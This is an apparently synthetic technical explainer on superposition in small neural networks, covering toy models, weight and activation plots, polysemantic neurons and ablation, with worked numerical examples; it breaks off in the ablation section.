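# Superposition of features in small neural networks: ablation, activation plots, spectral analysis and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

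## What is superposition, and why study it in small networks?

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "input 7 is on" or "the text is in French". The directions that represent the features therefore overlap, but later layers can often still recover each feature. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its weights and internal values. Researchers in this field would like to read a network the way one reads a program, a goal stated explicitly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Superposition makes this difficult because it mixes many features into each number that a researcher can inspect.

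### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is the value of that coordinate on a given input. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector in an m-dimensional activation space.

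Interpretation would be easy if each neuron stood for one feature, but only some do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to little besides curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare.

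The usual response is to look for features in directions of activation space instead of single neurons. A layer's activation vector is then treated as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If "the text is in French" has direction w₁ and "the text is about cooking" has direction w₂, a French recipe produces roughly w₁ + w₂. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If all the directions have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles, so the dot product of any two is zero), each reading is exactly the value of its own feature. If w₁ and w₂ have a dot product of 0.2, the reading for French rises by 0.2 whenever the text is about cooking, whatever its language, and this error is called interference.

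A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer with m neurons can represent up to m features without overlap, but some must overlap if there are more (*Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026). These overlaps can be small, because the number of almost orthogonal directions, within any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension. A wide layer therefore has room for far more features than neurons if a little interference is acceptable.

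Interference is rare when features are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. If two sparse features rarely occur together, they will seldom interfere with each other, however much their directions overlap.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this trade-off with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They represent three features in two dimensions by placing red, green and blue at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with one third of full red is then at (1/3, 0). So is a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. The two colours therefore can't be told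 apart from the point alone. If at most two primaries may occur at once, every permitted colour has its own point, but salmon and white are excluded because they use all three.

The definition of a feature in a real network is not settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, admits mixtures such as "cat plus car", which seem to be combinations of features rather than features themselves. The second, any property a human understands, excludes properties that a network might discover before people do. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. Small experiments can avoid the problem because the experimenter decides what the features are.

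### The toy model of 2022

A toy model, in this literature, is a small network trained on synthetic data whose true features the experimenter chose. The one that Elhage and colleagues built has become the standard. Its input is a vector x of n numbers, each of which counts as one feature. Every x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from it:

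h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and its i-th column, W_i, is the direction of feature i. The network reads the features back out with the transpose W^T, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Using the same matrix to write and read the features makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. It also means that the network only multiplies its input by W^T W before adding the bias and applying the ReLU. W^T W is the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between all pairs of feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and its other entries are their overlaps.

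Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)^2

This is squared error, summed over inputs and features, with each feature weighted by an importance I_i. The weights reflect that some features help a task more than others. For example, detecting floppy ears is very useful to a network that must tell dog breeds apart. In one of the basic experiments, the network has 5 dimensions for 20 features and importance falls as 0.7^i, so an error on the last feature adds about a thousandth as much to the loss as the same error on the first. Depending on sparsity and importance, the trained network drops a feature, gives it its own dimension, or represents it in dimensions shared with other features.

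Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, the model is linear, and Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that its loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second is interference, which grows with every overlap between features, positive or negative. In the linear model, representing a feature beyond the m-th adds at least as much interference as it removes from the first term. The model therefore keeps the m most important features and discards the rest at any level of sparsity.

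With the ReLU, the same calculation for inputs in which exactly one feature is on, at value 1, gives

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

A negative overlap now adds no error, because the ReLU turns the negative reading of an absent feature into zero, which is correct. As S approaches 1, inputs with one feature on, or none, dominate the loss. The network can therefore place directions at obtuse angles with almost no increase in loss when the data is very sparse.

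The bias corrects for small positive overlaps between feature directions. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, and only the first feature is on, at value 1. The readings are 1 and 0.2, and the second is false. Adding a bias of −0.2 to both readings gives 0.8 and 0, which removes the false reading but also lowers the true one. Multiplying the Gram matrix and the bias by 1.25 restores the first reading to exactly 1 and leaves the second at 0. Other inputs are still distorted. A feature on at 0.5 reads 0.375, and two features on together at value 1 both read 1.25. The bias therefore removes false readings of absent features but distorts some readings of present ones, which is worthwhile only if most features are absent most of the time.

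### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and a single number to hold them. Let f₁ and f₂ each be either 0 or 1, and write the first along +1 and the second along −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is the toy model with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Four inputs are possible:

| f₁, f₂ | h | ReLU(h), ReLU(−h) | Correct? |
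|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | no, on both |

When both features are on, they cancel, and the network outputs 0 for both, as if neither were present. No other way of decoding h could separate these two cases, because h is the same in the first and last rows. Features with values between 0 and 1 can cancel partly. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give h = 0.5, which the network decodes as 0.5 and 0.

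How much this matters depends on how often the features coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work the case out exactly for independent features that are each on with probability p. Their yardstick is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a method that does no better than always guessing the average. An error of size 1 occurs when both features are on, which happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p). Hence

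R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0 at p = 0.5, so the scheme doesn't help with features that are active half the time. It rises to about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and about 0.99 at p = 0.01, and approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, does not improve as the features become rarer. Its best possible score is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), the variance of f₁ alone, while h has variance 2p(1 − p) because it contains two independent features. The squared correlation is therefore 1/2 for every p. Sparsity doesn't help because both features become rare together and the linear decoder cannot cut off the negative half of h. For dense features, with p above 1/3, the linear decoder scores higher than the ReLU.

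The result affects how to interpret a linear probe, which is a linear decoder trained to predict a chosen feature from a layer's activations. A probe may score poorly even though the feature is present, because the feature may be encoded in a form that the next layer can decode using its ReLUs but a linear probe cannot.

When features are sparse, sharing the dimension between two features gives a lower error than devoting it to one. Storing f₁ perfectly and always reading f₂ as 0 gives a total average squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that this baseline is a little too weak, since a network that drops a feature can still guess its average, as the bias in the toy model allows. The error is then p(1 − p), and sharing with the same ReLU readout is better only when p is below 1/3.

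### A definition in terms of directions

The example illustrates both conditions in the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). A set of features is in superposition if, first, each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and second, a single decoder recovers every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. The second condition excludes features that overlap but can't be recovered. Whether a set qualifies also depends on which decoders are allowed. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features in one dimension are in superposition for p up to 1/11 if the decoder can use a ReLU, but not if it must be linear. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, and use the term linear superposition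 when a linear decoder is enough.

Two non-orthogonal directions can meet the two conditions even in a space with enough dimensions for them to be orthogonal. Superposition is interesting because of the claim that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and testing that claim also requires counting the features. Shi and colleagues therefore divide the largest number of features that meet both conditions by the number of dimensions. Orthogonal features cannot score above 1, and the two-feature example scores 2 under the ReLU decoder when p is small.

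This definition doesn't mention neurons, because every neuron in a layer can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* is named for this distinction.

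In the 2022 toy model, the rotation would not even change the output. The model applies no ReLU to the vector h, so rotating W leaves W^T W and every prediction unchanged. In a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, rotation does matter, and training has some reason to line features up with individual neurons. Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons in such layers, but it is not the only cause. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights left several features on the same neuron although the layer had enough neurons for all of them. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

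### Storing features and computing new ones

The discussion so far covers only storage, in which the toy model compresses its input features and then reconstructs them. A useful layer must also compute new features that were not in its input. A network computes in superposition when one layer computes more new features than it has neurons.

A network that stores two features well may still be unable to compute some functions of them. Consider again h = f₁ − f₂ with rare features, where the ReLU decoder recovers each feature with R² close to 1. A later layer that receives h can compute whether exactly one feature is on, as ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), but not whether both are on, because h is 0 both when both are on and when neither is. The input with both features on is so rare that it barely affects the average storage error, but it is the only input on which the new feature "f₁ and f₂" equals 1.

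Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute absolute values with shared neurons. Theorists have since shown that computing certain families of logical functions takes far more neurons than storing their results, so evidence that a network stores features in superposition does not show that it also computes in superposition.

### What small networks offer, and what they cannot guarantee

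In a language model the features are unknown, so any method that claims to find them can be checked only by indirect measures, such as how well the recovered parts rebuild the activations, and these can mislead badly. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary of directions. The experimenters drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated activations from them and trained autoencoders with 3,200 units. Two common designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance, which looks respectable, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close counterpart in the dictionary, a failure that could be detected only because the true directions were known.

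Small networks are useful mainly because they can provide ground truth, meaning features or mechanisms known in advance, against which researchers can check a method's output. Elhage and colleagues say that in their model, sparse structure in superposition is a fact about the network and not just one helpful interpretation of it. An experimenter can also write the weights by hand, so that the mechanism is known as well as the features. *Computation in superposition*, a 2026 post, does this for a network that picks out the names of famous people and needs 12 neurons for 64 names. It then compares this design with a six-neuron network trained on the task.

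Small networks can also be tested exhaustively. Twelve on/off inputs have only 4,096 combinations, so one can run the network on all of them and find rare failures that a random sample would miss. Retraining takes very little compute, so one can repeat a run many times to separate regular behaviour from accidents of a single run. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others to map when two features share one dimension.

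Findings from small networks may not carry over to real ones. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy models, and later work gives a concrete reason for doubt. The features in their main experiments are independent, whereas real features are correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. Prieto and colleagues kept the toy architecture but replaced the synthetic data with records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia, so the features were still known but had real correlations. Under strong compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the trained networks arranged related words in clusters and the months in a circle. Overlap between words that tend to occur together helped reconstruction, because the presence of "December" was useful evidence for "Christmas". When features are independent,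 interference is instead treated as noise for the ReLU to remove. Testing a method only on independent features therefore doesn't show how it handles the kind of overlap that text produces.

A small network is better for showing that a method fails than for showing that it works in general. If a technique misses features that the experimenter planted, or reports features that are not there, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success shows only that the technique can work under the conditions of the test.

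Four methods are common enough and measure different enough things to be worth testing in this way. Plotting the weights, the Gram matrix or the activations makes shared neurons and overlapping directions visible. Ablation removes or replaces a neuron, a direction or a piece of the weights and measures how the output changes. Spectral analysis studies the singular values or eigenvalues of a weight or activation matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along particular directions. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) approximates a matrix of activations as the product of two smaller matrices, one of which must have no negative entries. The resulting components are candidate features.

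## What can be seen by plotting weights and activations?

Plotting is the simplest of the four methods and usually the first to try. It needs only the trained weights, or the activations on some inputs, and leaves the network unchanged. In the 2022 toy model, plots were enough to show that superposition occurs. They are less reliable evidence about single neurons, because networks with and without superposition can produce the same plot.

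### The Gram matrix as a heatmap

The toy model's weight matrix W is hard to read because rotating it changes its entries but not the network's output. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot W^T W as a grid of coloured squares, with a row and column for each feature, ordered from most to least important. A diagonal square is near 1 if the network represents the feature fully and near 0 if the network leaves it out. A coloured square off the diagonal means that two features have overlapping directions, and its sign shows whether one raises or lowers the reading of the other.

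A strip beside the grid shows the bias. A dropped feature has a positive bias equal to its average value, which is the best constant guess. A feature with a dimension to itself has a bias of zero. Negative biases usually occur with small positive overlaps, which they cut off.

The same information fits into one bar per feature. The length of the bar is |W_i|, and its colour encodes

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

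where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 if no other direction overlaps with that of feature i. At 1 or above, the other features together can activate the direction as strongly as feature i itself. Two features of length 1 that point in opposite directions each score exactly 1.

With 20 features, 5 dimensions and dense data, the heatmap shows only five bright squares, all on the diagonal. The linear model gives the same result at every sparsity. As sparsity rises, off-diagonal squares appear first among the less important features, which form pairs pointing in opposite directions. At high sparsity, every feature overlaps with others, and positive overlaps and negative biases appear. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gives essentially the same results.

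A heatmap of only some features can hide superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a larger model on two sets of features, where the features in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were almost orthogonal, so a heatmap of only one set would show a nearly clean diagonal even though the model as a whole was in superposition.

Off-diagonal squares also need careful interpretation, because they can be side effects of packing many features together, with no role in the task. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on a single example.

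### Feature directions as arrows

If the hidden layer has two dimensions, each column of W can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Elhage and colleagues did this for five features of varying importance:

| Sparsity S | Arrangement of the arrows |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features at right angles, the other three dropped |
| 80% | The four most important features in two opposite pairs, the fifth dropped |
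| 90% | All five features in a pentagon |

In the pentagon, a negative bias helps cancel interference between neighbouring features. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so at length 1 their dot product is about 0.31, while arrows two places apart have a dot product of about −0.81. The ReLU removes only the negative overlaps. To output 0 for an inactive feature when its neighbour has value 1, and still output 1 for that neighbour, the network would need a bias of about −0.45 and arrows about 1.20 long. The trained networks use a slight negative bias and lengthen the arrows to compensate, so the arrows' distance beyond the unit circle indicates how much positive interference the network is correcting.

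Elhage and colleagues also varied how often one of five features was on, leaving the other four unchanged. When all five were equally important and each was on 5 per cent of the time, they formed a regular pentagon. The other four moved away from the varied feature as it became more frequent and towards it as it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Training often failed to find the best arrangement, so the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. An arrow plot from a single run may therefore show a failure of training rather than the arrangement with the lowest loss.

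Arrow plots stop at three dimensions, and projecting a larger space onto a page can mislead. The directions (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) are orthogonal, but a plot of their first two coordinates draws them as the same arrow. For larger models, Elhage and colleagues instead calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The sum now includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5. They plotted these scores for models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the points clustered at a few values, including 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). They suspect this geometry is at least partly specific to the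 toy model.

### A phase diagram for one extra feature

The arrow plots suggest that features move abruptly between being dropped, sharing a dimension and having one to themselves. To isolate the effect, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the proportion of the time that the features were on from 100 to 1 per cent. The resulting phase diagram colours each combination by what happened to the second feature, and its three regions have fairly sharp boundaries.

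Ignoring the bias, a short calculation explains the shape. Let q = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is on, and r the importance of the second feature. The expected losses are

keep only the first: r·q/3

keep only the second: q/3

store both in opposite directions: (1 + r)·q²/6

The first two follow because the square of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. In the third arrangement errors occur only when both features are on, with probability q². Each reading then falls short by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Sharing is best when

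q < 2·min(1, r)/(1 + r)

If two features are equally important, sharing is best at any q below 1. If one is ten times as important as the other, sharing is best only when q is below about 0.18. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundary because two loss curves cross there.

The bias changes these limits because it can reduce the loss from both dropping and sharing. A network that drops the second feature can use the bias to output that feature's average, which lowers the loss from r·q/3 to r·(q/3 − q²/4). A network that shares can use a small positive bias to make up part of the shortfall when both features are on. For equally important features that are on 60 per cent of the time, a bias of 0.15 lowers the loss from sharing from 0.12 to about 0.104, compared with 0.11 for dropping one and outputting its average. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved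 the case without a bias exactly and found another arrangement for frequent, important features. Both weights are about 0.71, so each output is the average of the two inputs. At equal importance its loss is also q/3 − q²/4, so it beats dropping a feature only because the calculation leaves out the bias. McGrath also found that the weights change smoothly in part of the diagram, which explains a blurred area where the three regions meet. Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions, so the three outcomes are a better guide to other networks than the exact boundaries.

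### Plotting training examples as well as features

The experiments above generate new data throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on fixed sets of T examples. They used 10,000 features and 2 hidden dimensions. Each feature was zero 99.9 per cent of the time, and they rescaled every example to length 1.

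When the number of training examples, T, was small, the arrows for the features formed a messy scatter. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden vector of each training example, WX_i, the points lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network had stored the examples in superposition rather than the features. This is possible because each example has about ten active features out of 10,000, and any two examples have only about a 1 per cent chance of sharing one. The examples are therefore almost orthogonal and never occur together, so they behave like very sparse features.

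With about 5,000 examples or more, the pattern reversed. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely failed to represent the other 9,995. Between the two regimes, neither plot showed a clear pattern, and the error on new data rose before it fell. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes but found that the pentagon appeared only at about 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also found that, across different sparsities, networks began to represent features once each had occurred about ten times in the training set.

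An untidy arrow plot could mean that the network lacks a simple structure, or that it has one for objects the experimenter did not plot. Experimenters can easily try training examples as well as features, even in a real network, because they know the examples even when they don't know the features. Chris Olah tried a related measure on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. A few examples scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to be strange-looking digits that the network may have memorised.

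### A hundred arrows in a plane

In *Alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein put far more than five features into two dimensions by changing the loss. They removed the ReLU, used 100 features, and chose one target feature for each training example. The loss measured only the error on the target, not on the other 99. Other features were also present in almost every example, at values up to 0.1.

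One plot colours each point of the hidden plane by the feature with the largest output there, dividing the plane into wedges. A feature counts as correctly classified if its own output is the largest when it alone is on. In the network shown, 31 of the 100 features pass. The failures occur where a neighbouring arrow is slightly longer. Evenly spaced arrows would be 3.6 degrees apart, and at that spacing, ignoring the bias, a neighbour only 0.2 per cent longer would produce the larger output.

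Commenters on the post objected that this loss makes the task too easy. With 100 evenly spaced arrows of length 1, turning on one feature gives each of its absent neighbours a reading of 0.998. The squared readings of all 99 absent features, positive and negative, add up to 49. The network can often pick out the strongest feature but can't determine which features are present, so the example does not meet the definition of superposition that requires recovering every feature's value. Roe and Goldstein accept that their result depends heavily on their loss, and argue that the ReLU is essential only under particular assumptions about the loss. The objection and the reply are compatible, but a crowded arrow plot should state what the network has to recover.

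### What a single neuron responds to

When a layer applies a ReLU to each neuron, rotating its weights changes the output, so the individual neurons are worth plotting. Elhage and colleagues draw each neuron as a bar divided into blocks, where the height of each block is the size of the weight from one feature. The number of visible blocks shows how many features the neuron represents, so a polysemantic neuron has more than one.

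"Toy Models of Superposition" plots each neuron's weights as a stack of blocks, one for each feature. It does this for networks with 10 features and 5 neurons, training 1,000 at each setting and keeping the one with the lowest loss. At low sparsity, each neuron had one block. As sparsity rose, more and more neurons had several, and one network could contain both kinds. In networks trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, many neurons had one large block and a few small ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker activations from a mixture. If a network has separate incoming and outgoing weights, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every output unchanged, so block heights are comparable between neurons only after rescaling.

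The bars omit the bias, which can change a neuron's function completely. Suppose two neurons both have weights of 1 from f₁ and f₂, but the second also has a bias of −1. Their bars are identical. Their activations over every possible input are not:

| f₁, f₂ | ReLU(f₁ + f₂) | ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first neuron responds to either feature, while the second computes "f₁ and f₂", which is arguably a single new feature. A plot over all inputs distinguishes the two neurons, but the number of on/off inputs doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion at 30 features.

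For larger networks, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and search for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the pattern they find depends on the dataset. It examined neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The questions from the website Quora that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and bags.

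Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron in BERT, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in activation space, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble each other. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

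Counting shared neurons has similar problems. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 that respond most strongly to each class of text in a dataset, and counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is in the list for more than one class. The lists for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlap by more than 60 per cent. However, two random lists of that size would overlap by about 30 per cent, and a neuron that responds to talk of films would appear in both review lists. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may also contain the same word, so a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank".

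### Mixed neurons without superposition

Even if these problems are solved and a neuron does respond to several features, the network doesn't necessarily use superposition. In the earlier example of two orthogonal features rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron's bar has two equal blocks, but the heatmap of the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A network with a ReLU on each neuron can still do this if it adds a bias. The first neuron receives h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, which is negative when only f₂ is on. Adding a bias of 0.71 to h₁ keeps it from going below zero for features between 0 and 1, and the next layer can subtract the 0.71 again. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons a bias in a network that only had to reproduce its input, training found this kind of solution, in which the biases became positive and the neurons behaved linearly.

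Sometimes a computation itself calls for mixed neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network with four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximates each square with ReLUs. Its neurons respond to both x and y, although there are only two inputs and four neurons. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the features, in which case the neurons are not mixed at all. They lie at 45 degrees to x and y, as in the rotation above.

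Mixed neurons can also arise by accident during training. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, explain how two features can end up on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. The random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for both features, and training then strengthens the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity. If the two features have opposite signs on the neuron and never occur together, a ReLU at the output removes the interference, so separating them would not lower the loss. Separating them would lower the loss if they often occurred together, so the effect probably depends on the training inputs.

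We can roughly estimate how many pairs of features would share a neuron by chance. If each of n features were assigned at random to one of m neurons, the expected number of such pairs would be n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features, that is about 50 pairs with 100 neurons, and still about 5 with 1,000.

Incidental polysemanticity differs from the rotation because the feature directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues say that a representation is in superposition if W^T W has no inverse, which is the case whenever one direction is a combination of others. By that test, two features in opposite directions on one neuron are in superposition even if the other neurons are unused. But if superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, such a pair is not evidence of it. Conversely, if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several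 of them. Finding mixed neurons is therefore a reason to examine and count the feature directions, which is possible in a toy model but requires another method when the features are unknown.

### Response and use

The toy model's heatmap has an advantage over most other plots because it shows W^T W, which together with the bias fully determines the network's output. A plot of one neuron's activations doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. A neuron can respond perfectly to a feature but have outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on the rest of the network. A neuron that detects Christmas can also correlate with December, because the two often occur in the same texts. Activation plots show these correlations, but testing whether the network uses them requires changing the neuron and measuring the effect on the output.

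## What does removing a neuron or a direction show?

Ablation removes or replaces part of a network to test whether the network uses that part. If a language model relies on one neuron to detect French, removing that neuron should worsen the model's predictions on French text but not on other text. Superposition complicates the test because most parts one could remove carry more than one feature.

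### Three choices in every ablation

The experimenter first chooses what to remove. It can be one neuron, a group of neurons, a direction in activation space, or even a piece of the weights. To remove a direction û of length 1 from an activation vector h, one projects it out:

h' = h − (h · û)û

Removing a direction û sets the component along û to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Removing a neuron is the special case in which û points along that neuron's axis.

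A neuron always passes some number to the next layer, so "removing" it means choosing another number to put in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements with one of their own, the optimal constant:

| Replacement | Value the neuron takes |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input |
| Mean | Its average activation over a dataset |
| Resampled | Its activation on another input, drawn at random |
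| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input without the property under study |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average |

The last choice is what to measure. Many studies report the rise in total loss, but this can hide the fact that a rare feature has been completely erased. If a feature is on in one input out of 1,000 and only the removed neuron carried it, the network fails on that input but performs as before on the other 999. Superposition is most useful for rare features, so studies need to measure the error for each feature separately. It also helps to separate inputs where the feature is on from those where it is off, since an ablation can erase real features and create false ones.

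### The table of damage

Removing each neuron in turn and measuring each feature gives a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every feature. The entry for neuron k and feature i is

D_ki = (error on feature i without neuron k) − (error on feature i in the intact network)

Take the toy model with four features in two opposite pairs, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no bias. Rotating all four directions by 45 degrees gives a second network with exactly the same outputs. Both are perfect on the four inputs in which a single feature is on at value 1. Setting one neuron to zero and adding up the squared errors over those four inputs gives this table:

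| Neuron removed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Original, neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotated, neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rotated, neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The totals are identical, but the damage is distributed differently. In the original network, removing a neuron erases one pair of features and leaves the other intact. In the rotated network, it halves the reading of whichever feature is on and adds a false reading of 0.5 for another. Superposition predicts both rows where a few features are harmed a lot and rows where many are harmed a little.

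In an ablation table with one row per neuron and one column per feature, a row with several entries shows only that the neuron contributes to several features. This can happen without superposition, for example when two orthogonal features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. A table with more columns than rows is better evidence of superposition, provided that the intact network can recover every feature in it.

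### Removing one direction from the pentagon

Removing a feature's own direction tests for overlap more directly than removing a neuron does. If another feature's direction makes an angle θ with the removed one, it keeps a fraction sin θ of its length. Orthogonal features keep their full length however the layer is rotated, so any loss of length shows overlap.

In the pentagon that plotting revealed, the five arrows point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Projecting out the first collapses the plane onto a line. The two neighbouring arrows keep 0.95 of their length and the two far ones keep 0.59. To see the effect on the output, use the arrows of length 1.20 and the bias of −0.45 that make the intact network exact when one feature is on at value 1. After the projection, the readings are:

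| The only feature on | Length left | Its own reading | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (removed) | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 or 5 (neighbours) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.36 for feature 3 or 4 |
| 3 or 4 (far side) | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.36 for feature 2 or 5 |

The far features almost disappear because projection removes a whole line, including the half that points away from feature 1, and their arrows lie only 36 degrees from that half. When feature 3 is on, the output shows feature 2 instead, at 0.36. The squared error is 1 for feature 1, 0.15 for each neighbour and 1.03 for each far feature, which adds up to 3.36 over the five inputs. Feature 1, which the experimenter meant to remove, accounts for only about 30 per cent of this total.

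A toy model allows a cleaner removal of feature 1 because its value f₁ is known. Subtracting f₁w₁ from h, which is called a counterfactual ablation, gives the vector that the network would have produced with feature 1 off, and the other four readings stay correct. In a real network f₁ has to be estimated, and an estimate read from h includes interference from the other features.

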